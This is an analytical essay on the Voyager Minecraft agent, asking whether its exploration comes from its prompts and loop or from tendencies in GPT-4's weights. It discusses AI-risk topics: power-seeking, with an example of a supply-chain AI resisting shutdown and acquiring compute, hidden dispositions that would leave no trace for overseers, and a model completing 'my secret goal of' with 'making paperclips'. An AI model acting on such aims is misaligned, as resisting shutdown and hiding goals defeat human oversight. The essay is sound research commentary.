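# Prompted curricula in language-model agents: does the drive to explore and acquire come from the prompt or from the model?

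## How Voyager gets a fixed language model to explore

Voyager is an AI agent that plays the video game Minecraft. A group from NVIDIA and four American universities built it in 2023 on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Minecraft has no storyline or set ending. Players explore a vast, automatically generated landscape, gather raw materials and progress from wooden tools to stone, iron and diamond ones. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports that the agent kept exploring, learning skills and making discoveries without human intervention.

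GPT-4 did not change while Voyager explored. It takes in text and returns text, and does nothing between requests, so it is not obvious where Voyager's drive comes from. ("Drive" here means whatever keeps the agent pursuing new tasks, and doesn't imply feelings.) Voyager uses a *prompted curriculum*, which is a sequence of tasks that a language model proposes for an agent in response to a prompt, without further training of the model.

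### The model and what surrounds it

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its *weights* are the numbers that set how strongly those units act on one another. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed while people use the model. The *context* is all the text the model receives in one call, including instructions, a description of the situation, retrieved notes, and earlier output. A fact can affect what the model writes only if it is in the weights or the context.

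The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training. In *pretraining*, developers run an enormous amount of data through the network for weeks or months, and a language model learns to predict text. The resulting *base model* is good at continuing a document but tends not to follow instructions. *Post-training* then refines it to follow instructions and answer questions, for instance by training it further on chosen examples, or by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising the ones they don't (reinforcement learning from human feedback). GPT-4 went through both stages, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The report also lists two limitations that matter for Voyager: the model can take in only a limited amount of context, and it does not learn from experience.

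The *scaffold* is everything besides the model that makes up an agent: the prompts, the control loop, the tools, the memory and the means of retrieving things from it. A simple example, from the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), is a calculator that a developer connects to a model to improve its arithmetic. Scaffolds can do much more without changing the model's weights. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models built scaffolds that raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 0.488 to 0.750. Gemini-3.5-flash, which started higher at 0.761, rose only to 0.871. These are gains in competence at tasks someone else had set, so they leave open whether a scaffold can supply a drive.

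### One task, from proposal to stored program

In the older arrangement, a person gave the agent a new task each time it finished one. Slides from a 2023 robot-learning course at UT Austin illustrate this exchange, then introduce the idea behind Voyager with the question "Why not let the agent propose the task itself?"

Wang and colleagues present the procedure as pseudocode, a short outline of a program. In it, GPT-4 proposes tasks, writes code, and checks whether the code worked. The pseudocode has a separate "agent" for each job, but all three are the same model with the same weights, and only the prompt differs. The jobs run in a loop whose condition is "true", so nothing inside the program stops it. The experiments ended because the researchers had set a limit on the number of rounds.

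Crafting a stone shovel can serve as an example, since the paper shows the failure and the repair for this task and the pseudocode supplies the steps around them. The process starts with the curriculum call, in which the program sends GPT-4 a description of the agent's situation and its record so far. GPT-4 returns some reasoning and one short task, here to craft a stone shovel. The program then searches the *skill library*, a store of programs the agent has written and kept, and puts the five most relevant into a second prompt along with the task. GPT-4 answers with a JavaScript function that uses ready-made commands for actions such as mining, crafting and smelting, and the program runs the function in the game.

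The first attempt fails. The game log shows that the agent needs two more planks to make sticks and two more sticks to make the shovel. A third call gives GPT-4 the task and the agent's current state, chiefly its inventory, and asks whether the task is complete. GPT-4 answers yes or no and gives advice. In one of the prompt's examples, the agent has the materials for a wooden pickaxe but hasn't made one, so the expected verdict is failure and the advice is the recipe.

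After a "no", the program calls GPT-4 to write the code again, adding the old code, the log, any error messages and the advice to the context. GPT-4's revised function counts the sticks, then the planks, makes whatever is missing, and then crafts the shovel. Once the check passes, the program saves the function in the library under a name like `craftStoneShovel()`, adds the task to the completed list and requests another task.

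If four rounds of code had failed, the program would have listed the shovel as a failed task and requested another task, just as it does after a success. The curriculum call can bring a failed task back later, when the agent has better tools or more programs to draw on.

GPT-4 occasionally proposed impossible tasks, such as crafting a copper sword or a copper chestplate, which the game did not then contain. In one case its code tried to make an "acacia axe" until the error message led it to make a wooden one. These mistakes suggest that the content of the tasks comes from the model's general knowledge of games and materials, since someone who knew Minecraft is unlikely to have included a copper sword in a list of tasks.

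### What the curriculum call receives

The curriculum prompt opens with *goal text*, the words that state the agent's aim (here, roughly, to discover as many diverse things as possible), followed by rules about what makes a suitable task. The program fills in the rest for each call. It lists what the agent is carrying and wearing, the kinds of block and creature within 32 blocks, other blocks the agent has seen recently, and any chests it has found, with their contents if it has opened them. It also gives the type of terrain, the time of day, the agent's health, hunger and position, and the tasks the agent has completed and failed.

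The curriculum prompt also includes answers written by GPT-3.5, an older and much cheaper OpenAI model. GPT-3.5 first receives the agent's situation and writes five to ten questions that might help in choosing a task, such as what a player can find in a sparse jungle. Each question comes with a concept ("sparse jungle"), which the program uses to look up a page in a Minecraft wiki. GPT-3.5 then answers the questions from those pages. Wang and colleagues call the wiki optional because, they say, GPT-3.5 already understands how the game works well enough.

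Not all of this reaches GPT-4 at the start. A warm-up schedule releases the information in steps, according to how many tasks the agent has completed:

| Tasks completed | What the program adds to the prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 | Core inventory (logs, planks, sticks, crafting table, furnace, dirt, coal, pickaxe, sword, axe), equipment, nearby blocks, position |
| 5 | Nearby creatures and other entities |
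| 7 | Full inventory |
| 10 | Other blocks seen recently, type of terrain |
| 15 | Health, hunger, time of day, answers to the self-asked questions |

The researchers say the schedule is meant to have the agent begin with basic skills and move on to more intricate ones, so it is a small form of human steering. A curriculum prompt that lists little besides wood, coal and dirt gives the model little basis for proposing anything but simple tools. Part of Voyager's orderly progression from easy tasks to hard ones may therefore come from the information the researchers withheld. The size of that part is unknown, because they used the same schedule in all their experiments and did not include it among the six design choices whose effects they tested.

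### Which models, and what stayed fixed

Voyager used gpt-4-0314 for the three main jobs and gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 for lesser ones, such as the questions and answers, hints on how to approach a task, and descriptions of stored programs. Both are the initial versions that OpenAI announced in March 2023, as its *Function calling and other API updates* shows. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to 0 for every call except the curriculum call, where they used 0.1 to encourage variety in the tasks.

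GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo had both been through post-training. The GPT-4 technical report states this for GPT-4, and SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes OpenAI's statement that gpt-3.5-turbo was "the same model used in the ChatGPT product", a chatbot that answers people's requests. Voyager therefore contains no base model. If some inclination to explore was already in the weights, it could have come from pretraining or post-training, and Voyager's results cannot separate the two.

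GPT-4's weights did not change during the runs. The researchers could only exchange text with the model through OpenAI's interface, so they could neither adjust its weights nor inspect them. Whatever Voyager gained over time was stored as text and code outside the model. In some other systems, the weights do change. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) treats one of these, SEAL, as an exception to the fixed-weight case. SEAL's developers train a model to write its own training data, and that data then leads to a lasting change in the model's weights.

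Wang and colleagues got roughly the same performance with a slightly later version, gpt-4-0613, so the behaviour did not depend on one particular set of weights. Outsiders now seem unable to rerun the original experiment exactly. The automation company Make's notice, *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*, lists gpt-4-0314 among the models that customers could no longer select from that date.

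### What Voyager achieved

Voyager found 63 different items within 160 prompting iterations, each in effect one round of writing and running code. Wang and colleagues report that this was 3.3 times as many items as the competing agents found, while the journal version of the paper, *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), reports 3.1 times as many. The agent also travelled 2.3 times as far as its competitors. It made its first wooden tool after about 6 iterations, compared with 92 for the best competitor, and was the only agent to reach diamond tools, which it did in one of three runs.

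The 2023 paper lists the items found in every run, which is useful because there were so few runs. Voyager's three runs yielded 63, 58 and 67 items. AutoGPT, a popular program that has a model break a large goal into smaller ones, yielded 11, 22 and 25. The factor of 3.3 compares Voyager with AutoGPT. The other two competitors were ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, and Reflexion, which adds reflection on past mistakes. ReAct never found more than 4 items, and Reflexion found 5 each time.

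All three competitors also had an acquisitive instruction, to "explore the world and get as many items as possible". One ReAct run with that instruction ended with dirt and a piece of dripstone. So telling a model in a loop to acquire things does not by itself produce much acquiring, which is some evidence against the view that the goal text alone explains Voyager's exploration.

The comparison doesn't show much more than this. The competing methods were built for text-only tasks, and the researchers had to adapt them to Minecraft. None had a skill library or a curriculum, and only Reflexion had the step that checks success, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these parts. A more serious problem is that counting items mixes drive with ability. An agent can get the same low count because it stops pursuing new items or because it constantly pursues them but its code keeps failing.

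### Three senses of acquisitiveness

Voyager plainly accumulates, and this tendency to keep gathering can naturally be called *acquisitiveness*. The term covers at least three kinds of behaviour, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The plainest form of acquisition in Voyager is gathering items, such as logs, iron ingots, a fishing rod and cooked mutton. Voyager also acquires skills and knowledge by adding each program that passes the check to a library, which can keep growing even when the agent's inventory is full.

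People who study AI risk worry about systems that seek resources or influence beyond what a task needs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines power-seeking as a tendency to preserve options and acquire resources that help with goals, whatever those goals are. Its example is a system that manages a company's supply chain and comes to prefer having its own computing resources and to resist shutdown at busy periods, because both help it keep supplies moving. A system can behave this way without desiring power. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) explains that this is because resources are useful for a very wide range of objectives.

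Voyager does not show this third kind. Mining cobblestone for a shovel is collecting what the task requires, and Wang and colleagues report no case of the agent reaching for anything outside the game. But the agent had almost no opportunity to do so, because it could act only through game commands. It also had no reason to protect itself or hoard against a loss, because if it died, it came back to life nearby with its inventory intact. The prompt for the checking call counts exceeding a task's requirements as a success, so an agent that gathered far more than it needed would have passed without being flagged. The absence of power-seeking in Voyager is therefore weak evidence about whether GPT-4 seeks power.

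### Where the drive might lie

The researchers describe Voyager's exploration as "self-driven" and its curriculum as driven by curiosity. They presented *Voyager* (2023) at a workshop on "Intrinsically Motivated Open-ended Learning", where "intrinsically motivated" means exploring without an outside reward. These phrases may just be shorthand. Taken literally, they imply that the agent has a drive of its own, even though its program contains a written goal and a loop with no exit.

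There are three possible explanations for the drive to explore and acquire in an agent whose weights never change. The drive may lie in the scaffold, with the goal text and the loop supplying all the persistence while the model only fills in the next step. The prompt may instead elicit a *disposition* already in the weights, meaning a stable tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, which the model has even when those conditions don't hold. Or the drive may belong to the model, prompt and memory working together, and to none of them alone.

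## The view that the drive lies in the scaffold

On the scaffold view, Voyager's drive to explore comes from the program, which repeatedly prompts GPT-4 for a next task and acts on the answer. GPT-4 supplies the knowledge used to choose each task, much as a librarian might recommend a book each morning to a reader who already wants to read.

The best evidence for this view is the wording of Voyager's prompts. Wang and colleagues printed them in full, so anyone can check how much of the agent's behaviour the researchers had asked for.

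### What the researchers asked for

The curriculum prompt starts by describing GPT-4 as "a helpful assistant that tells me the next immediate task". The next sentence states the goal of "me", an imaginary player: "My ultimate goal is to discover as many diverse things as possible". The player also wants to accomplish diverse tasks and become the best in the world at Minecraft. GPT-4 gets no aim of its own apart from being helpful. Post-training had taught it to follow instructions, so it would probably have served the player's goal whatever its leanings were, if it had any.

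The prompt later lists eight numbered criteria. The first makes GPT-4 a mentor who takes account of the player's progress, and the second requires it to be specific about what to collect, craft or kill. The third requires the answer to be one short phrase that follows a pattern such as "Mine [quantity] [block]", with similar patterns for crafting, smelting, killing, cooking and equipping. Almost all of these actions put something new in the player's inventory. The list of patterns ends in "etc.", so other verbs were possible, but a model that copies the listed patterns will mostly propose getting items.

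Criterion 4 keeps tasks within the player's reach. Criterion 5, the most openly acquisitive, requires novel and interesting tasks. Under it, the player should look for rare resources, upgrade tools and equipment with better materials, and avoid repeating the same thing. Criterion 6 allows a repeated task only when the player needs more resources for something harder.

The last two criteria rule out other activities. Under criterion 7, GPT-4 must not propose building or digging a shelter, even at night, because the player wants to explore rather than stay in one place. Criterion 8 excludes tasks that the program cannot verify from the player's status, including all placing, building, planting and trading. Many people play Minecraft mainly to build houses or run farms. Without those activities, GPT-4 has little left to propose except gathering, crafting and fighting.

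The researchers put some of GPT-4's instructions in the labels for the game data. The "Equipment" label includes an instruction to have the player put on any better armour in the inventory, and the "Chests" label includes one to have the player open unknown chests and look inside. In the prompt's one sample answer, the inventory is empty and the proposed task is to get a log. GPT-3.5, which writes the background questions, receives nearly the same goal text, along with sample questions about finding diamond ore and using a furnace to upgrade equipment.

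An instruction-following model with no interest in acquiring anything would therefore probably propose much the same tasks. GPT-4 may still have had such an interest, but explaining the tasks doesn't require assuming one.

### Where the persistence comes from

The goal text explains what Voyager pursues, but Voyager persists because its loop has no exit. The response format consists of some reasoning and a task, so GPT-4 has no set way to signal that the player has done enough. The published pseudocode passes whatever GPT-4 returns as the task directly to the code-writing call.

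In Voyager, GPT-4 does not carry a conversation from one task to the next. To save money, the researchers sent it a fresh pair of prompts each time. Continuity between tasks comes from the program's lists of completed and failed tasks, its skill library and the state of the game. The researchers also forbade GPT-4 to write infinite loops in its code, so only their program was meant to run indefinitely.

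The scaffold also drives the acquisition of skills. When a program passes the check, a line in the scaffold saves it, without GPT-4 deciding to keep it. The code-writing prompt includes an instruction to make each function generic because later functions will reuse it. A model with no drive to improve itself would therefore fill the library just as fast.

Wang and colleagues liken the curriculum to *novelty search*, a method in which a program favours whatever differs most from what it has already found. The comparison fits this view because the search procedure selects for newness, as the people who wrote it intended, without the candidates having any desire to be new.

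### What the ablations measured

In an *ablation*, researchers remove or replace one part of a system and run it again to see what that part contributed. Wang and colleagues did this for six parts of Voyager and counted the different items the agent found. Five of the changes bear on the question of drive:

| Change | What chose the tasks | Effect on items found |
|---|---|---|
| Random curriculum | A random draw from 101 items | 93% fewer |
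| Manual curriculum | A fixed list of ten steps | Fewer |
| No check on success | GPT-4 with the usual prompt | 73% fewer |
| GPT-3.5 writes the code | GPT-4 with the usual prompt | Voyager with GPT-4 code found 5.7 times as many |
| No skill library | GPT-4 with the usual prompt | Progress levels off late in the run |

The 93% drop suggests that the order of tasks matters, which is a narrower conclusion than that GPT-4's proposals drive the exploration. To build the random curriculum, Wang and colleagues took 101 items that Voyager had obtained in its own runs and had the program pick one at random as the next task. Every item was therefore obtainable, but not necessarily at that moment. An agent with an empty inventory might be assigned an iron chestplate, which requires iron, and getting iron requires a stone pickaxe and a furnace. Wang and colleagues themselves explain the drop by saying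 that some tasks are too hard when the agent attempts them out of order.

Like the original, the random curriculum set the agent one item after another for as long as the run lasted, but no model chose the items. The agent's pursuit of new things stayed constant while its success collapsed, so the 93% drop measures the effect of a sensible order. GPT-4 supplied that order from its knowledge of the game, and on the scaffold view this is what the model contributes.

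The manual curriculum was sensibly ordered but finite. Its ten steps started with three logs, went through a crafting table, wooden and stone pickaxes, a furnace and an iron pickaxe, and ended with one diamond. A fixed list like this can't adjust to a desert with no trees. It also aims at a single item, so a count of different items was likely to favour the open-ended curriculum.

The item count in the table reflects ability as well as drive. In the last three rows, GPT-4 received the usual goal text and proposed the tasks, yet the count still fell, in two cases steeply. One of the steep drops came when GPT-3.5 wrote the code, which is no reason to think GPT-4's drive was weaker.

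The Voyager researchers did not run two informative experiments. First, they never removed the goal text while leaving GPT-4 to propose tasks, since the random and manual curricula replaced both the goal text and the model. If GPT-4 had kept proposing rarer materials and better tools under a neutral prompt, that would have counted against the scaffold view. Second, they never gave the curriculum call to a different kind of model, which would have shown whether the pattern depended on GPT-4's particular weights. Their one rerun with a later version of GPT-4 comes closest, but two versions of the same model may well have the same tendencies. Some later experiments on other agents do leave out the goal, but Voyager's ablations can't show what would have happened in Voyager without it.

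### One model and one goal in different programs

The comparison with the competing agents comes closer to isolating the scaffold's effect. AutoGPT, ReAct and Reflexion all called GPT-4 and had the same instruction to get as many items as possible, but AutoGPT found several times as many as either of the other two.

ReAct and Reflexion wrote code, revised it three times and started again, with the same broad instruction throughout. Neither program broke "as many items as possible" into smaller goals such as "get a log". Wang and colleagues attributed the poor results to this, describing the goal as too abstract to carry out without a suitable curriculum. AutoGPT did break the goal down, and the researchers also built the pursuit of new items into its control loop by having the program call for a new plan if three subgoals in a row produced no new item.

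The agents accumulated more when people had programmed more of the steps for pursuing a goal. This supports the scaffold view if "scaffold" means the whole program and not just the goal text. The support is weak, though, because the extra steps make the agents more capable as well as more persistent.

A different test in the paper shows that people could easily redirect Voyager. The researchers emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a new world and asked for a single item: a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava or a compass. GPT-4 broke the request into steps. Voyager succeeded in all three attempts at each item, after about 20 rounds of code on average. In another demonstration, people took over the curriculum or the checking, and the agent built a house and a Nether portal, a gateway to another part of the game, although its usual instructions excluded building.

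These results fit a model that works on whatever its prompt specifies. They would be stronger evidence if the researchers had recorded what else the agent picked up. The researchers reported only whether the agent obtained the item and how long it took, and an agent inclined to hoard could have done equally well.

### Why a fixed model may not count as curious

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues on more theoretical grounds that current language-model agents explore "stochastically", by drawing varied outputs from a model that doesn't change. It also argues that people should stop calling this curiosity.

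Their argument starts from what a language model computes. Given a context, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text:

p(next piece | context; weights)

An agent then turns these probabilities into actions through some procedure, which may involve a temperature setting, a search over several answers or the retrieval of stored notes. As the agent acts, the context changes and the procedure may change too, but the weights stay the same. So GPT-4 would produce the same probabilities for the same context before and after a long Voyager run. Amayuelas and colleagues call the changing actions and contexts *interaction-level exploration*, in contrast to *model-level adaptation*, where an agent improves whatever it uses to predict its environment.

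They think curiosity requires the second because of how researchers have used the word in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. Early designs rewarded an agent for errors in its predictions, but such an agent could get endless reward from a television showing random noise, which it could never learn to predict. Later designs instead rewarded the agent for reducing its errors. In this sense, a curious agent seeks out the places where it expects to learn something.

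Amayuelas and colleagues turn this into five requirements, which they call commitments:

1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions partly for how much they should improve its predictions.
4. The improvement outlasts the context in which it arose.
5. The agent decides for itself what to investigate.

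An agent that meets the first four conditions is curious about a subject someone has given it. Only open-ended curiosity requires the fifth. Their example is an agent studying a new material. A merely stochastic agent thinks up varied hypotheses and tests them in any order, whereas a curious one works out what each hypothesis predicts, runs the experiment that will best distinguish between them, and uses the result to choose the next one.

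Voyager fails this standard, they argue, because no part of it makes predictions about the game and scores them. The skill library grows and its contents affect what the agent does, but the agent doesn't choose tasks based on what it will learn from them. Criterion 5 in the curriculum prompt does make novelty a goal, but the agent's first piece of lapis lazuli is new even if mining it teaches the agent nothing about how the game works.

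One objection is that language models do learn within a context, since their predictions often improve as examples and observations accumulate. Some researchers describe this *in-context learning* as a kind of statistical inference, in which the model works out which familiar pattern it is seeing. Amayuelas and colleagues accept much of this, and grant that in-context learning can meet the first two commitments, with some limitations. But they say that it doesn't make the agent choose actions for the sake of learning, and that the improvement disappears when the observations drop out of the context. In their view, different prompting or sampling cannot fix either problem.

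The fixed weights matter less to this argument than they seem to. Amayuelas and colleagues praise WorldLLM, which they say meets the first four commitments without changing any weights. It keeps written hypotheses about its environment, revises them based on what happens, and chooses actions using signals such as prediction error. Voyager therefore lacks parts that someone could add to its scaffold, and the resulting curiosity would also come from the scaffold, at least in large part.

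The argument is a good reason not to take "curiosity-driven" literally when Wang and colleagues apply it to Voyager, but a weaker reason to think that GPT-4 contributes no drive. An agent can gather things relentlessly without caring what it learns from them. Fixed weights might also give high probability to acquisitive proposals across a wide range of contexts, and that would be a disposition even though the weights never change. Amayuelas and colleagues themselves say that when the relevant computation may be hidden inside a network, the right conclusion is that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, not that it is absent. They judge Voyager by its published design, but GPT-4 picks the tasks, and the design doesn't reveal how.

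### Whether readable goals make agents safer

If people wrote an agent's aim in plain language, they can read and change it. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini base a safety argument on this. Their "language agents" are programs that call a language model repeatedly and store goals, beliefs and plans as sentences. Voyager is one of their examples.

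Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast language agents with systems that acquire their aims through rewards. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys in a world with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to a world with few chests and many keys, it collected keys as well as opening chests. Training had produced an acquisitive habit that nobody had specified. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect that a language agent told to open chests, and told that keys are useful for this, would collect only as many keys as it needs, because a model like GPT-4 can understand that extra keys won't help it open more chests.

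Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate how this could affect the risk that people lose control of a very capable AI and suffer a catastrophe. Joseph Carlsmith's estimates in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* imply a chance of about 10% if such AI is built. They lower three of the probabilities he multiplied together, and get about 0.05% with large reductions or 1.9% with modest ones. The reductions are their own judgements, so the figures show how much they think the risk would fall and are not evidence that they are right.

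Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument depends on something close to the scaffold view, because editing the goal makes an agent safe only if the goal text, and not some habit in the weights, determines what the agent pursues. Their claim about the keys is a prediction about how the model would behave, and Voyager can't test it because its prompt includes an explicit request for rare resources. GPT-4 was also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they list among the methods that can instil unintended behaviour. A language agent could therefore inherit a habit like the key-collecting from the model inside it.

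They consider that a future model might have goals of its own. They reply that the model in a language agent doesn't know that its answers drive an agent, so it has no reason to mislead anyone. They add that since its weights stay fixed, it could pursue a long-term plan only by writing the plan into the agent's memory, where people could find it.

The first part of this reply looks doubtful for Voyager, because the code-writing prompt tells GPT-4 to write functions that control "the bot", which is a fair indication of what its output is for. The second part counts against secret plans, but a disposition doesn't need a plan. The same weights produce the answer to every curriculum call, so a leaning towards acquisition could affect each answer separately and leave nothing suspicious in memory. People could read every task the model produced and still be unable to tell whether "mine a diamond"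 came from the goal text or from the leaning.

Published criticism has focused instead on misuse. Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that agents that are easier to align are also easier for malicious people to use, so their overall effect on safety may be bad. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, answers that many of the harms Yum lists, such as wider surveillance, could occur whether or not anyone adopts language agents. He says Yum should consider the difference that adopting them makes, and that Yum leaves catastrophes from misaligned AI out of the comparison. The exchange doesn't help locate the drive, since Yum accepts that language agents are easier to align.

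In an informal comment on the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper, a reader pointed out that people plan with beliefs and desires stored in their brains as well as any they write down, and asked how much of those beliefs and desires text can capture. The reader was asking how well language agents would plan, but the question applies equally to safety, because nobody can read or edit what the text fails to capture.

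### What the ban on shelters suggests

The researchers may have banned shelters in criterion 7 of the curriculum prompt because GPT-4 kept proposing them. Monsters come out at night in Minecraft, and taking shelter is ordinary advice for a beginner. If GPT-4 did keep proposing shelters, it had defaults of its own, and it is too simple to say that it only answered the question.

This is an inference, because Wang and colleagues published the finished prompt but no earlier drafts or account of what GPT-4 proposed before they added the line. They also had other reasons to rule out shelters. The program couldn't detect whether a structure was complete, which is the reason given in criterion 8 for avoiding building tasks. The prompt for background questions excludes building as "too hard for me to do". Since an agent that died came back with its inventory intact, a shelter would also have protected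 very little.

Still, those reasons don't fully explain the wording. Criterion 8 already covers building, so a separate line about shelters looks redundant unless shelters were a particular problem. The phrase "even if it's at night" refers to the time when a careful player would stop and dig in. And the reason given in criterion 7 is that the player wants to keep exploring, with no mention of what the program can verify. The guess is plausible, though a draft of the prompt from before the ban would be better evidence than close reading.

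If GPT-4 did have this default, it was a cautious one that would have kept the agent in one place, and the researchers had to add instructions to roam. That would weaken the claim that the model contributes nothing of its own, but support the claim that people supplied the push to explore.

It would not also show that GPT-4 lacked an inclination to acquire things. People write corrections against behaviour they don't want, and these researchers wanted an agent that gathered things, so they would have had no reason to add a line correcting that inclination if GPT-4 had it.

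## The view that the prompt draws out tendencies the model already has

If GPT-4 did keep proposing shelters, it had habits that nobody had written into the prompt. On the *elicitation* view, the prompt brought out behaviour whose basis was already in the weights. GPT-4 learned from large amounts of text by people who explore, collect and compete, and on this view Voyager's curriculum prompt drew out their way of choosing what to do next.

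The best argument for the view is that the goal text is too short to explain what the agent did. Suppose a player is standing in a forest with a stone pickaxe. Picking a new kind of flower, cooking a pork chop and looking for iron would all count as discovering something. An experienced player goes for the iron, because iron makes better tools, which open up more of the game. "Discover as many diverse things as possible" doesn't include that judgement, so GPT-4 had to supply most of it.

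### What GPT-4 added to one task

The "copper sword", one of the impossible tasks that Wang and colleagues report, shows how the prompt and GPT-4 divided the work.

The prompt already contained the "Craft" pattern and the request for upgrades, so the push towards better gear came from the researchers.

The choice of a sword, the choice of copper and the timing of the task all came from GPT-4. It can't have copied the copper sword from the inventory or the list of completed tasks, because the item doesn't exist. GPT-3.5's background answers could have contained the same error, but then a model would still have invented the item. Most likely, GPT-4 combined things it had learned from text, such as that Minecraft's swords come in a series of materials and that people make weapons out of metal.

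So the example supports the elicitation view on the content of the task and the scaffold view on its direction. Someone who holds the elicitation view could add that deciding which upgrade is worth the effort takes some grasp of what players care about, as well as facts about recipes. If people had written about Minecraft mainly as a game for cataloguing flowers, the same goal text might have produced a very different agent.

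### A weak claim and a strong claim

The view combines two claims that need different evidence. The weak claim is that a model can produce goal-seeking behaviour when prompted to. The strong claim is that it tends to do so even with little instruction, for instance when the prompt contains no goal.

People who hold the scaffold view already grant that GPT-4 supplied the knowledge behind each task, so they can accept the weak claim but not the strong one, which puts some of the drive in the model's weights. Voyager fits both claims equally well, since every curriculum call included the goal text.

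### Models that imitate people with goals

Several accounts of language models explain how training on text could produce goal-seeking behaviour. People write documents to achieve something, but a model in training sees only the documents. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that the model can still learn about the writers' states of mind. Given some text, it can infer and represent what the likely writer was like, including their beliefs and goals. That representation can then influence what the model writes next, much as a person's intentions influence what they say.

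Andreas's account supports the weak claim. In it, the goals belong to a writer whom the model infers, and the model represents them while it processes a particular context. The weights hold the ability to form such representations. He says language models model intentional communication only in a "specific, narrow sense", and he describes them as building blocks for systems that act intentionally.

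Andreas wrote before Voyager existed, so applying his argument to it is an extrapolation. Voyager's curriculum prompt portrays an ambitious player talking to a mentor. If Andreas is right, GPT-4 would represent a mentor who takes that ambition seriously, and this would shape the tasks it proposes. His argument gives no reason to expect the same ambition when the context portrays nobody ambitious.

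The pseudonymous writer Janus describes GPT models as simulators. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *janus simulators* explains that GPT simulates how texts unfold, much as physics simulates how events unfold. Any goals belong to the characters in the text, and the simulator will run a character with the opposite goals just as readily. The post retells a story about a user who asked GPT a question and got a poor answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question and got a good one. In Janus's account, GPT was first continuing a text that contained the question, rather than trying to answer it, and texts like that often continue with a poor answer.

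The story is a clear case of elicitation, since the model could have given the better answer all along. It also counts against assuming that the model leaned toward that answer, because it didn't give it until someone described a character who would. Janus doesn't discuss Voyager in this argument, but if the same holds there, GPT-4 might produce a restless explorer under one prompt and a contented farmer under another.

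*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares a chatbot to a player in twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and answers yes or no until the other person guesses it. A chatbot playing the same part never commits to an object, and each answer it gives narrows the set of objects that fit all its answers so far. The paper suggests that a chatbot's roles work the same way, with the conversation ruling out more and more of them. It adds that the model need not explicitly represent any of these roles.

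If the same is true of Voyager, which is again an extrapolation, GPT-4 would start each call with no settled ambition. The words "mentor" and "my ultimate goal" would immediately rule out most of the roles it could play. This would happen again for each task, because the program sent fresh prompts every time. But the instructions and weights stayed the same, so the agent could explore steadily without the model keeping the role of explorer between calls.

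### The Assistant as a character

In a more recent account, the model has a stable character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe in *The Persona Selection Model* how they and others at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think about AI assistants. They say a model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, meaning characters based on real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of these, which they call the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

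They illustrate the first stage with a story they gave to the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the story, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, without knowing that he wants it too. The base model continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. To do this, it had to keep track of what each character wanted, and it did so without having been trained as an agent, which is good evidence for the weak claim.

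Marks and colleagues think it is risky to attribute goals to the model but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, just as a reader can discuss what David wants. Unlike David, whose ambition ends with the story, the Assistant has preferences from post-training that carry over from one conversation to the next. Such a preference could be a disposition, so this account is compatible with the strong claim.

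One of their experiments tests whether such preferences show up when nobody asks for them. The researchers wrote a message in which a user offers the model one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. In one version, heads meant calculating the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, which earlier tests had shown to be among Claude Sonnet 4.5's most preferred tasks. Tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, and the model continued the user's text. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variations on the message, it consistently gave the preferred outcome a higher probability. The base model usually gave each outcome about 50%.

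Of these accounts, this experiment best supports the strong claim. The prompt stated no goal, and the model was predicting someone else's words, yet its preferences affected the prediction. But the preference was for harmless tasks over harmful ones, which a model could have without any interest in exploring or acquiring. The base model's result also suggests that this preference came from post-training, so the experiment doesn't support a version of the strong claim in which models get their preferences from pretraining on human text alone.

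Other observations point the other way. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat format, it treated the words as part of a programming notebook file and continued the file instead of writing a poem. The Assistant's most basic tendency, to help, disappeared without the chat format. Marks and colleagues say that post-trained models usually behave like base models outside a chat and show few signs of coherent goals there.

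They also describe a prompt that referred to a goal without specifying it. They began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that turns everything into paperclips is a standard example in writing about AI risk. The researchers find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal, and they think the model picked a typical secret goal for an AI from the stories in its training data. As with the copper sword, the model drew on human writing to fill in what the prompt left out, but this time it supplied the goal itself, and the goal was acquisitive. The prompt strongly suggested a sinister answer, though, so this is still evidence for the weak claim.

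Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant accounts for all of a model's goals. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent that only plays the Assistant. They also consider an intermediate case in which post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing between personas. If it always chose the most engaging persona, the model would in effect seek users' attention, even if no persona had that goal. They say their evidence doesn't settle the question, and that the persona account could become less accurate as developers do more post-training.

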